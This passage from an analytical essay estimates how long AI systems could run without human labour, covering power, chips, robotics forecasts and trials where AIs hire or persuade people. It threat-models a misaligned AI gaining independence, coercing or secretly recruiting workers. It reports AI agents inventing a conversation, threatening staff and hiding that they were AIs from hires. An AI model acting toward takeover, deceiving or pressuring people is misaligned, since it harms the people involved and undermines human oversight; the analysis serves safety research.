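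"Resolve" here means moving the job to spare machines. The broken machine still has to be repaired, and at the *SIGMA* cluster the repair time depended mainly on when the chip's outside servicers could do the work. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) estimate that a large job on a university system with 1,056 GPUs would need 5% extra capacity to keep running almost without a break, even though each server was available more than 99% of the time. Their estimate assumes that people keep repairing what fails. Without repairs, a 5% reserve would last less than a year at a 9% annual failure rate, and about two and a half years at 2%.

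Robots do little of the physical work so far. Some operators use walking robots to patrol and read gauges, and Microsoft researchers have described prototypes that unplug and clean fibre-optic connections. Operators are also wary of letting AI control the power and cooling. In the Uptime survey, 71% would trust a well-trained AI to analyse sensor data, but only 16% would let it change the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment.

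In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) models the work robots would have to do in an orbital data centre, where a resident technician would be extremely expensive. The figures are not based on an operating orbital data centre. For each megawatt of computing, he estimates about 400 standard service operations a year, taking 560 to 700 hours of robot time. Only about 70 of these repair or replace worn-out parts. The rest, over 80%, swap working hardware for newer versions, and an AI that kept its old chips could skip them.

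The model depends on every part being a cartridge that a robot can pull out, and today's data centres are not built that way. Even then, Turyshev wants no more than about one operation in a thousand to need outside help, and he expects human visits to become worthwhile once a cluster reaches tens of megawatts.

### Electricity

A data centre's own electrical system is its most common point of failure. In the Uptime survey, 56% of operators who had had an outage blamed power for the most recent serious one. The researchers attribute most such outages to equipment on site, such as backup batteries, transfer switches and generators. Nearly all operators have some spare power equipment, so a single fault usually does no harm. But 89% of those who had an outage thought better management or procedures could have prevented it, which suggests that the spares depend on people looking after them well.

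AI data centers also depend on the people who run the electric grid. Roughly 400,000 people work in generating, transmitting and distributing electricity in the United States. A gas-fired plant may need only a few dozen staff, whereas a nuclear plant employs several hundred. Software already matches supply to demand from second to second, and automatic switches cut off faulty lines, but people repair storm damage, deliver fuel, trim trees near power lines and restart equipment that has stopped.

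Restarting a power grid after a blackout is the hardest part of running it without people. On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. By the next morning engineers had restored almost all of the supply, using hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco. Without people in the control rooms and substations, the power would probably have stayed off. Few people have this skill. When Covid reached New York in March 2020, about three dozen of the operators who run the state's grid moved into their control centres to avoid infection.

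No country has tested how long its grid would run unattended. Gas plants keep little fuel on site and rely on pipelines, while coal plants often have weeks of coal but need people to handle it. My guess is that a grid would last a few days, or a few weeks in mild weather, before a storm or a failed power station caused a collapse that nobody was there to reverse. A data centre would then have minutes of battery power and usually one to four days of diesel.

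An AI could last longer with its own power supply. The Abilene site has gas turbines, which need operators and a pipeline that keeps flowing. Solar panels need much less attention, but to supply one gigawatt around the clock they would cover something like 80 square kilometres of a sunny region and need enormous batteries for the night. An AI that ran only a small fraction of its chips could manage with far fewer panels and batteries.

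Cooling would fail at about the same time as the power, since pumps and fans run on electricity. With the power on, cooling might run for weeks or months before clogged filters, leaks or untreated water became serious, but dense racks of GPUs overheat within minutes if the coolant stops. Jean Zay's accounts spread the cost of its power equipment over 25 years and of its cooling over 20, which shows how long such equipment can last when people service it.

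### Chip factories

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024. Few of them touch the product in a modern chip factory. A wafer, the silicon disc that is made into chips, goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry it from machine to machine, and software chooses the route. Technicians clean and repair the machines, and when the share of working chips falls, engineers work out why.

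Companies often describe their newest fabs as almost fully automatic. Bosch still planned for about 700 staff at the highly automated fab it opened in Dresden in 2021, which makes chips much simpler than GPUs. Korean newspapers reported in 2023 that Samsung wanted its fabs to run without workers by 2030. That is a goal, and independent evidence of a fab making advanced chips without people would be a much stronger sign that AI's dependence on human work was ending.

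A chip fab whose staff left would probably run for some hours or days, with machines stopping one after another because of faults and missed maintenance. Restarting would take much longer. Samsung had to shut its Austin fab in February 2021 when the local utility cut its power during a winter storm. The company had enough warning to stop production in an orderly way but still needed about six weeks to return to normal.

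Some of the machines are also a bottleneck. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on wafers with light, and ASML, a Dutch company with more than 40,000 employees, is the only maker of the type that prints the finest patterns. In these machines, a laser hits tiny drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light. Some of the tin ends up on the mirror that collects the light, so engineers have to replace the mirror from time to time. ASML keeps its own engineers near its customers' fabs for jobs like this. They resemble the sixty engineers in the earlier invented example, and training replacements would be hard without ASML's help.

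### Skill that nobody has written down

Some of what these engineers know is tacit knowledge, which is skill that nobody has written down, often because the people who have it can't fully explain it. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one.

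Chip makers have organised their operations around this problem. From the 1990s Intel required each new fab to copy an existing one in every detail it could, because its engineers could not always tell which details affected the chips. In 2023 TSMC blamed a delay at its first advanced fab in Arizona on a lack of skilled workers and sent technicians from Taiwan. By late 2024 its head of American operations claimed that the share of good chips was slightly higher in Arizona than at comparable plants in Taiwan. With the help of experienced people, tacit knowledge had been transferred overseas in a few years.

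In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

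Cotra replies that companies could train AI on these tasks, and would have a strong reason to, because they can't get enough chips. Alternatively, she says, an AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automating the workers would be as profitable as she expects. He suspects that fabs have already automated most routine tasks and keep people to handle the exceptions.

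I find the first reply stronger. Fabs already record enormous amounts of data about their machines, and technicians could wear cameras while they work. Trial and error is harder in a fab than in most places, because the equipment is extremely expensive and a mistake in an early step may not show up until engineers test the finished chip weeks later. Test wafers and intermediate measurements shorten the wait, but an AI learning alone could still ruin a lot of work before it understood why. It would have far less trouble learning while the experts were still there to correct it. Tacit knowledge therefore gives people leverage only until they have taught it to AI systems, and their employers have good commercial reasons to ask them to.

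The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, objected that the incentive is strong for a famous bottleneck such as a TSMC fab, but weaker for the thousands of obscure components further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover those, just as a single general AI model came to cover many kinds of writing and coding.

### Mines and materials

Chip factories need very pure silicon, special gases, copper and dozens of other materials, and data centres need far more copper and steel. Some mines need few people at the rock face. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains at its iron mines in Western Australia from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, but people at the mines still maintain the trucks. Lee argues that automation generally leaves some work that people must do on site. If robots do 99% of a task at a mine in Chile and a person is needed for the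 other 1%, that person has to be in Chile. He guesses that this kind of work would need millions of people across the economy, perhaps tens of millions.

Recent supply disruptions give some idea of how long stocks last. Two Ukrainian companies made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in some lithography lasers, until the Russian invasion stopped them in March 2022. Chip makers kept producing by using their stocks and finding other suppliers. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene closed the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. The larger mining company there resumed production within about two weeks, before the interruption caused a serious shortage. These cases show that factories can survive a gap of weeks or months in the supply of one material, but not what would happen if every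 mine closed at once.

### What would stop first

Each of these studies and incidents covers one layer, and often one company's equipment, so ordering the layers means combining figures collected for other purposes. The times below are rough estimates, except those for GPUs.

| Layer | How long it would run without people | When a data centre would feel the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Public grid | Days, perhaps a few weeks | Within days of a collapse, when the diesel ran out |
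| Power and cooling on site | Weeks to months, if outside electricity continued | At the first fault that spare equipment could not cover |
| GPUs already installed | Several years, in falling numbers | Gradually |
| Chip factories and lithography | Hours to days | Years later, when too few working chips were left |
| Mines and materials | Stocks would last weeks to months | Later still, through the factories |

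The invented figures in the earlier example put power, cooling and chips in the right order. The real gap between power and chips may be wider, since a data centre with only diesel backup has days of power rather than two weeks, and old GPUs may run longer than five years.

An AI could go longest without the workers whose skills are scarcest. If ASML's engineers refused to work, chip production would suffer badly, but an AI in a finished data centre might not be affected for years, and could use that time to replace them. Electricians and grid operators could cut off its power within days, but far more of them would have to refuse together.

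## How soon machines could replace that work

An AI could do without all these workers if machines took over each job before that job's buffer ran out. Forecasts of when machines could do every job range from a few years to never, and much of the disagreement is about robots rather than software.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra (2026) wrote in *Self-sufficient AI* that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, the AIs could probably go on living and growing for centuries.

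Cotra's definition requires AIs that already run the machinery, not just AIs that could. Suppose an AI could operate power stations through robots, but people still built and maintained the stations. If everyone died, the AI might not build enough robots in time to save the grid. Cotra expects only a short gap between AIs being able to do this work and actually doing it. She thinks AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold them back for more than a couple of years.

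She thinks the danger could begin before AIs are self-sufficient, since they might take control while people still did some of the work. She notes in the same Planned Obsolescence essay that AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need. She also expects a period in which AIs and robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace.

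In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra separates three thresholds for any industry. An industry reaches adequacy when machines alone could produce something, however little. It reaches parity when removing the machines would hurt output more than removing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Farming has not even reached adequacy. Tractors and harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow, but if every farmer stopped work, the harvest would be zero.

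Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting AIs could learn mining, electrical work and chip making from far less data than today's systems need, so automating the AI supply chain would mainly require building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them. Adequacy matters most for an AI cut off from human help, because a chip factory running at a tenth of its old speed might still keep the AI supplied, even though it would bankrupt its owner.

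When Cotra and Lee debated the question in 2026, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He based this on years of reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee thinks they needed no major breakthrough, and he attributes the delay to some mixture of engineering work, maintenance and thin profits. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but he expects the company to need years to spread them across the country. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argues that getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

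These precedents show how slowly people have scaled up robots. Cotra assumes that AIs much more capable than today's would do the engineering, which is help no delivery company has had. She and Lee also disagree about how quickly such AIs could invent something radically new, such as tiny machines that copy themselves, which might make humanoid robots unnecessary. Lee accepts that smart enough AIs would probably succeed, but thinks it could take decades.

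### Hands, repairs and the last one per cent

Cotra and Lee agree that companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, and that these robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects poor software is the main reason. If so, better AI could very quickly make existing robots useful workers.

Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it. Dancing, which people find hard, is comparatively easy for a robot. Some worry that existing sensors cannot record the sensations that guide a human hand, which would leave AI with nothing to learn the skill from. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for weak cameras.

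Lee's other big concern is upkeep. A human body works for decades and heals its own cuts, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on one charge and break within days. He doubts that anyone would buy a robot that had to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor had worn out.

An AI without human workers might accept robots that are too unreliable for commercial use. Suppose each robot works for seven days before it breaks, and mending it takes another robot two days. Repairs would use about 29% of the robots' working time, which few factory owners would tolerate, but the rest would be free for other work. If each repair took eight days, the robots could not keep themselves going, however many there were. Such an AI therefore needs robots that can do more work between breakdowns than it takes to mend them, including the work of making spare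 parts.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about scaling up production than their forecasts suggest. Cotra asked whether one should simply extend the trend if robots had bodies as good as ours and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production is under way, but he does not think the trend has started. Even once the first robot with all the necessary abilities exists, he would allow another 10 to 20 years to make the 100 million or billion he has in mind. Reliability is harder to extrapolate than output. Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly a decade ago, and nobody could say how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which means making a hundredth as many mistakes.

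Lee's last objection is that companies have little reason to automate a job completely. A cheap robot arm can often do 90% of a task if somebody puts a box of parts beside it, and paying that person costs less than buying a robot that can walk. He expects automation to reach 95–99% of many jobs and stay there for a long time.

The last 1% of the work could require far more than 1% of the people. Suppose 30 million people now do the work that keeps AI running, and machines take over 99% of their hours. The remaining hours would fill 300,000 full-time jobs. But if the work is spread over a million sites, and each site needs someone within reach, a million people would have to stay, most with little to do. Travelling crews or robots that people control remotely would reduce that number.

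A misaligned AI would have a reason to automate the last 1% even at a loss, because it would gain independence. While people still approved its budgets, though, it would have to explain why it wanted to spend so much to replace a few cheap workers. Cotra suggests watching for such steps, since an AI that tried to take over soon would be trying to make itself more self-sufficient.

### A thousand people or tens of millions

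Cotra asked Lee about an easier milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people keep an AI population going. They would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions, so none of them would need to know how a chip factory works. She later said she was imagining thousands of people alongside millions of robots.

Lee agreed that something like this could come a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, if people were willing. He hoped they would refuse. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because on-site work such as climbing telephone poles is so widely spread, though he admitted he did not know the exact number.

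Part of this gap may come from different assumptions about how much the machines would have to produce. Lee was describing a modern society, with its many products and all their inputs. An AI that wanted only to keep one cluster of chips running for ten years would need far fewer products, and it could leave the chip factories idle for some of that time.

The number of people an AI depends on determines what kind of cooperation it would need. Cotra guesses that AI today depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. To compel that many, an AI would need something like the German occupation of France, with police, tax offices and ration cards still working. If it needed only a thousand recruits, they could live on one guarded site. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

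AI-directed human labour would also increase the number of people who could do the work. In the earlier examples, workers had the most leverage when the AI needed fifty of sixty engineers. If the AI has learned what the engineers know and can pass it on through an earpiece, almost any able-bodied adult can replace them. Among 100 million adults, 99.99% could refuse and the AI would still have 10,000 volunteers, ten times as many as it needed. Trials would be needed to show how well people work under such instructions, and a fab would be a hard place to start.

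A small workforce has one drawback for the AI. A government could more easily find, blockade or win over a thousand people in one place than millions spread across an economy.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's 2025 analysis *The Industrial Explosion* estimates how quickly AI could expand physical production. It describes three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories and nanotechnology.

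During the stage of AI-directed labour, workers wear phones or other sensors, and AI advises each of them while it plans the work of the whole factory. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, for three reasons. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and AI might bring everyone up to their level. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average. People who had lost office jobs would move into manual work, which could double the workforce. Multiplying these three factors gives an increase of 9 to 12 times.

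The gains may overlap, since some firms are productive because they employ the best workers. Others are productive because they own better machines, which advice through an earpiece cannot supply. A chemical reaction also takes just as long with an excellent operator as with an average one. Tenfold therefore looks closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate. Even if the tenfold estimate is right, this is the stage when an AI would most need people to act, because nearly all the extra output would come from people's physical work.

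The second stage begins when robots can do all the physical work, including making more robots. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would then take to double. Both assume today's physical technology and AI that controls robots as well as people control their own bodies.

Forethought estimates how quickly factories could multiply by comparing what they produce with what they cost. If a factory worth $1 billion made $1 billion worth of new factories and machines each year, the stock could double in a year. Forethought says that American manufacturing produced "$2.6bn" of value in 2022 using "$5.4bn" of physical capital. Given the size of the American economy, it must mean trillions, but the ratio is the same. That ratio implies a doubling time of about two years. Forethought then assumes that very capable AI management would make factories two to four times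 as productive, cutting the doubling time to a year or less.

The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively, would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only the rent on factory space, and rapid growth would require new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. To account for this, Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years. It then halves that figure because AI would replace the human designers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price, which again gives about a year or less.

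Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because abundant AI labour shortens both estimates. Forethought's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix with the calculation ends with "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Both calculations also leave out the problems Lee raises, because they assume that robots with today's bodies could do the work if the AI controlling them were good enough.

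Forethought expects robots to become cheaper with experience, so that growth would speed up after every one to five doublings. In the nanotechnology stage, very small machines would do the building, since small things can be built faster. Forethought uses animals to estimate the limit. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so it suggests that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. It accepts that such simple creatures may be a poor model for machines that have to rebuild an economy.

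### From 100,000 robots to ten million

Suppose an AI depends on the work of ten million people, one robot can replace one worker, and the world starts with 100,000 capable robots. The number of robots would have to grow a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings.

| Time to double | Years to ten million at a constant rate | Years if the rate doubles after every three doublings |
|---|---|---|
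| One year | 7 | 5 |
| Two years | 13 | 9 |
| Six years | 40 | 28 |

The starting figure is reasonable, since Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecasts that total installations will pass 100,000 by 2027. But those are robots of today's quality, and the calculation requires robots that can do the jobs.

The assumption that one robot replaces one worker matters far less than whether robots can do the work at all. If each robot did half a worker's job, the AI would need 20 million robots instead of ten million, and that extra doubling would add one year at the fastest rate and six at the slowest. The world already has more than 4.6 million industrial robots, nearly half of the ten million, but most of them could not change a fan in a data centre.

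Even the fastest path is much too slow to save the power supply, which would last only days or weeks without people. The AI would not have to replace everyone at once, but replacing the roughly 400,000 people who run the American electricity system would still take two doublings from 100,000 robots, or two to twelve years. To survive people refusing to work, the AI would need those robots in place before the refusal began. Old chips, unlike the power supply, might well last until the end of the five-year path.

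### What humanoid robots do now

Production is growing quickly from a small base. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Other counts for the same months range from about 19,000 to the market research firm IDC's figure of nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). Counterpoint counted another 16,000 between July and September, for a nine-month total of more than 38,000, according to IT之家's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

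Counts of humanoid robots differ partly because they use different definitions. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites more than 13,000 shipments, while the International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000, leaving out robots for consumers and armies. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* quotes the federation's secretary general as saying that many of the robots it did count were not doing productive work.

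Forecasts for 2030 vary too. IDC (2026) expects more than 510,000 shipments that year, while Bank of America expects 1.2 million. The bank's yearly forecasts, listed in Finance.ua's *У світі за рік продали лише 7000 людиноподібних роботів*, rise steadily and add up to about 2.8 million robots by the end of 2030. If no robot wore out, the total would pass ten million in 2033 if shipments then grew by 50% a year, or in 2036 if they stayed at 1.2 million a year. But the bank's forecast starts with 90,000 shipments in 2026, and the actual number will probably be far lower. The market analyst Marco Wang expects no commercial turning point until after 2032, which he blames on scarce training data, hardware that wears out and missing safety standards.

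Few of these robots do the kind of work an AI would need. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% went into entertainment, research or data collection, according to Counterpoint Research. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total. Most of the growth from July to September came from places such as theme parks and shops, while factories and warehouses were still testing the robots.

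In those factories, the robots do simple jobs slowly. UBTech, a large Chinese maker, told the Financial Times in January that its latest model was 30–50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes (published in The Irish Times as *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, 2026). At a Chinese car-parts workshop, robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that they succeed more than 98% of the time, after some 15,000 practice grasps. At that rate, they would have failed on up to 1,200 of the 60,000 parts they have handled. Humanoids are not expected to do wiring, welding or painting in car plants for at least another eight years, according to the same article.

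In one pilot on a seat-belt parts line, a robot finished a step in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a human worker, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). The 12.9 seconds seems to be the robot's best time, not its average. The manager of another robot company told Xinhua that humanoids could perform single steps well but could not run a whole production flow without people.

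Varied work is harder to automate than repetitive work. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a robot made by the company Figure loaded 90,000 metal parts over eleven months, repeating the same operation. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* says that such robots slow down or stop if the part or its position changes. In repair work, the part or its position differs in almost every job.

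In the most encouraging result for Cotra's view, Figure's newer software completed 56% of attempts at household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 homes it had not seen before. A version without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports these as Figure's own numbers, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them. If they hold up, they show that better training can improve a robot a great deal without a better body. But a robot that fails at almost half its attempts at household tasks is still far from being able to service a substation.

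Robots have also begun to enter the AI supply chain. The chipmaker Texas Instruments has bought robots from UBTech for its semiconductor plants, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. The purchase alone does not show what the robots can do there.

### What would change their minds

Cotra said she would push her forecast back if general-purpose robot software stagnated over the next few years. She would also like to see graphs of the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids that factories make. If the hands stay poor, she wants to know whether that is because nobody knows how to build a good one or because a good one would cost too much to sell. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids by most counts, has a spin-off that claims to have built a hand with touch sensors over its whole surface. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent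 Global Market Share* includes the company's account but no test of what the hand can do.

Cotra most wants a map of the whole AI supply chain that shows which tasks people do and how many of those people could disappear without affecting the AIs. If her timeline is right, that map should show machines taking over more tasks every few years, whether or not the machines are humanoid.

Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, and above all their cost and how easily people can repair them. He said a rapid rise in numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good, because cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the equipment with bigger knobs. The rise in shipments during 2026 is the kind of evidence he described, but we can infer little from it about reliability or repair costs.

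If robot arms and driverless trucks spread quickly but humanoids stayed rare, Cotra would count it as progress towards self-sufficient AI, while Lee would take it as a sign that people were keeping the last 1% of the work. Lee would start to worry once employers could put a humanoid straight into a growing share of existing jobs. By that measure, the roughly 4,000 robots that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 matter more than the other 18,000.

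## Trials in which AI systems get people to act

Until robots can change a fan or repair a cable, an AI that needs such work done has to get people to do it. Since 2025, several groups have let AI systems hire people, persuade them or guide their manual work. The results bear on whether an AI could get people to work for it without forcing them, though none of the groups was testing a takeover.

### Shops that an AI runs and people staff

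In *Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying. The AI chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, but it could not fill the fridge. It was told that staff at Andon Labs, the AI safety company that helped run the experiment, would do physical work for an hourly fee, and it emailed them when it wanted something restocked.

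The AI had little trouble getting this work done, because the staff had agreed to it in advance. They also acted as its wholesaler without telling it. It was much worse at making money. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It once described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Any unhappy customer can make that threat, but the AI could not have carried it out, because its email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

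Anthropic and Andon Labs then upgraded the model. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that better tools and a newer model ended most of the loss-making weeks, and that the project expanded to New York and London. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines with more than 500 users and total sales of over $14,000, before costs. A year after the start, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted people could run his own company's vending machines much better. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that Wall Street Journal reporters testing one of the machines manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

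Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. The shop needed staff every day, so Luna advertised jobs on the recruitment site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that mentioning this in the advertisement would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones. It also tried to hire a painter for the shop front who turned out to be in Afghanistan.

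Luna was better at hiring people than at managing them. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it kept issuing warnings and arranging training until Andon Labs told it to search its records. It then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Their involvement fits poorly with Petersson's description of businesses without a human decision-maker. Forgetfulness may not fully explain the delay, because Luna had promised in *On Running a Real Business*, a page written in its name, to work with a struggling employee before firing one.

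Luna also lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened, and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. In June, two doctors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised it, and the purchase took about two weeks of emails. A data centre with months of spare cooling capacity could keep running under a manager like this for a while, but not if it needed an electrician the same night.

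Mona, an AI running on Google's Gemini model, manages Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which opened in April 2026. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that within days of receiving the lease, Mona had advertised jobs, scheduled interviews and rejected applicants with too little experience of specialty coffee. It hired two baristas and manages them through Slack. They make the coffee and serve the customers (Brooks, 2026, *The barista is human*).

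The baristas also catch Mona's mistakes. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas now display its odder purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. An AI with something to hide would want employees to correct its orders without making them public.

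The staffed shops have not yet paid for themselves. Andon Market has made no profit, and the café had sold a little over $5,700 worth of food and drink by early May, with less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). An AI that relied on paying people to keep a data centre running for ten years would need a much steadier income. It might earn that more easily by writing software than by running shops, so the shops are better evidence on whether people will work for an AI than on whether it could afford them.

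These trials are weaker evidence than they seem that an AI operating in secret could get people to work for it. Andon Labs formally employs everyone at Andon Market and guarantees their pay, and Petersson says the company would step in if Luna, the AI, made an illegal or unethical decision. The workers accepted jobs with a real company that could answer for the AI. An AI operating in secret would have to find a company to employ people and answer for it, or invent one.

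### Hiring strangers

Andon Labs has also let an AI hire someone without a job interview or an employment contract with the company. According to its own account, *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, the company asked its office AI, Bengt, to get a gym assembled. Bengt found a worker online, phoned him with instructions, watched him through a camera and paid him about ten times the minimum wage. It did not tell him it was an AI or that it was watching. When Andon Labs called him afterwards, the worker said he had already guessed it was an AI, because the caller "sounded like a bot". He thought it was funny and had no complaints.

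This resembles the earlier example of the technician who installs new chips because a work order has arrived, except that this worker suspected an AI had sent the order and did the job anyway. But he was one man doing one harmless job at an office, and he had reason to expect to be paid.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, aims to make it routine for AI agents to hire people. An agent searches profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task and pays when someone has done it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's own count of more than 776,000 sign-ups. People can sign up without committing to any work, so the listings are better evidence of how much the site is used.

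Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. The listings offered 12,049 places for workers, at a median price of $25 each, and attracted 50,953 applications, more than four for every place. Only 295 places were filled, about 2%. (Mehta and Deshkumar at one point call these 295 listings, but their breakdown makes sense only if they are places.) Nine listings, mostly campaigns to buy attention on social media, accounted for 194 of the filled places. Of the 37 listings that requesters had marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled. One of the two researchers applied for a job, followed an Instagram page as asked and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

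It is also unclear how many of the employers were AIs. About a third of the listings came through channels meant for software, but people can use those too. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including every one that came through a software channel, so workers could not tell from a listing whether a person or an AI had posted it.

As of 31 May, little of the market was clearly run by AI. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman. The platforms labelled only 72 as coming from an agent or bot, under 20 displayed names. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the listings. Two rival sites were nearly empty.

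Almost half the listings, 378, asked for something in the physical world, which is what an AI without a body would want. As proof, 289 listings asked for photographs, 207 for video and 241 for evidence of the worker's identity. An employer that cannot visit the site needs some way to check the work, but a photograph of a new fan does not show whether it is wired correctly. Of the listings labelled as coming from agents, 75% asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of those labelled human. YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis, because the comparison was made after looking at the data and the labels are unreliable.

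Neither study followed workers through a job, so they are evidence about advertising for workers, not about the work itself. They do suggest that small tasks attract enough willing applicants, since in February there were far more applicants than filled places. But an AI that needed a high-voltage transformer serviced would probably do better to call an established electrical contractor than to post a $25 task.

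### What a donation shows

An AI that could not pay people might still persuade them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The 6,923 participants held 18,978 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

Most of the conversations were about British policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and were paid to prepare. On a 100-point scale, they shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than they did. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the AI had to keep its messages as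 short as a debater's and write them as slowly.

In the final experiment, eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference between the AI and the canvassers is better established.

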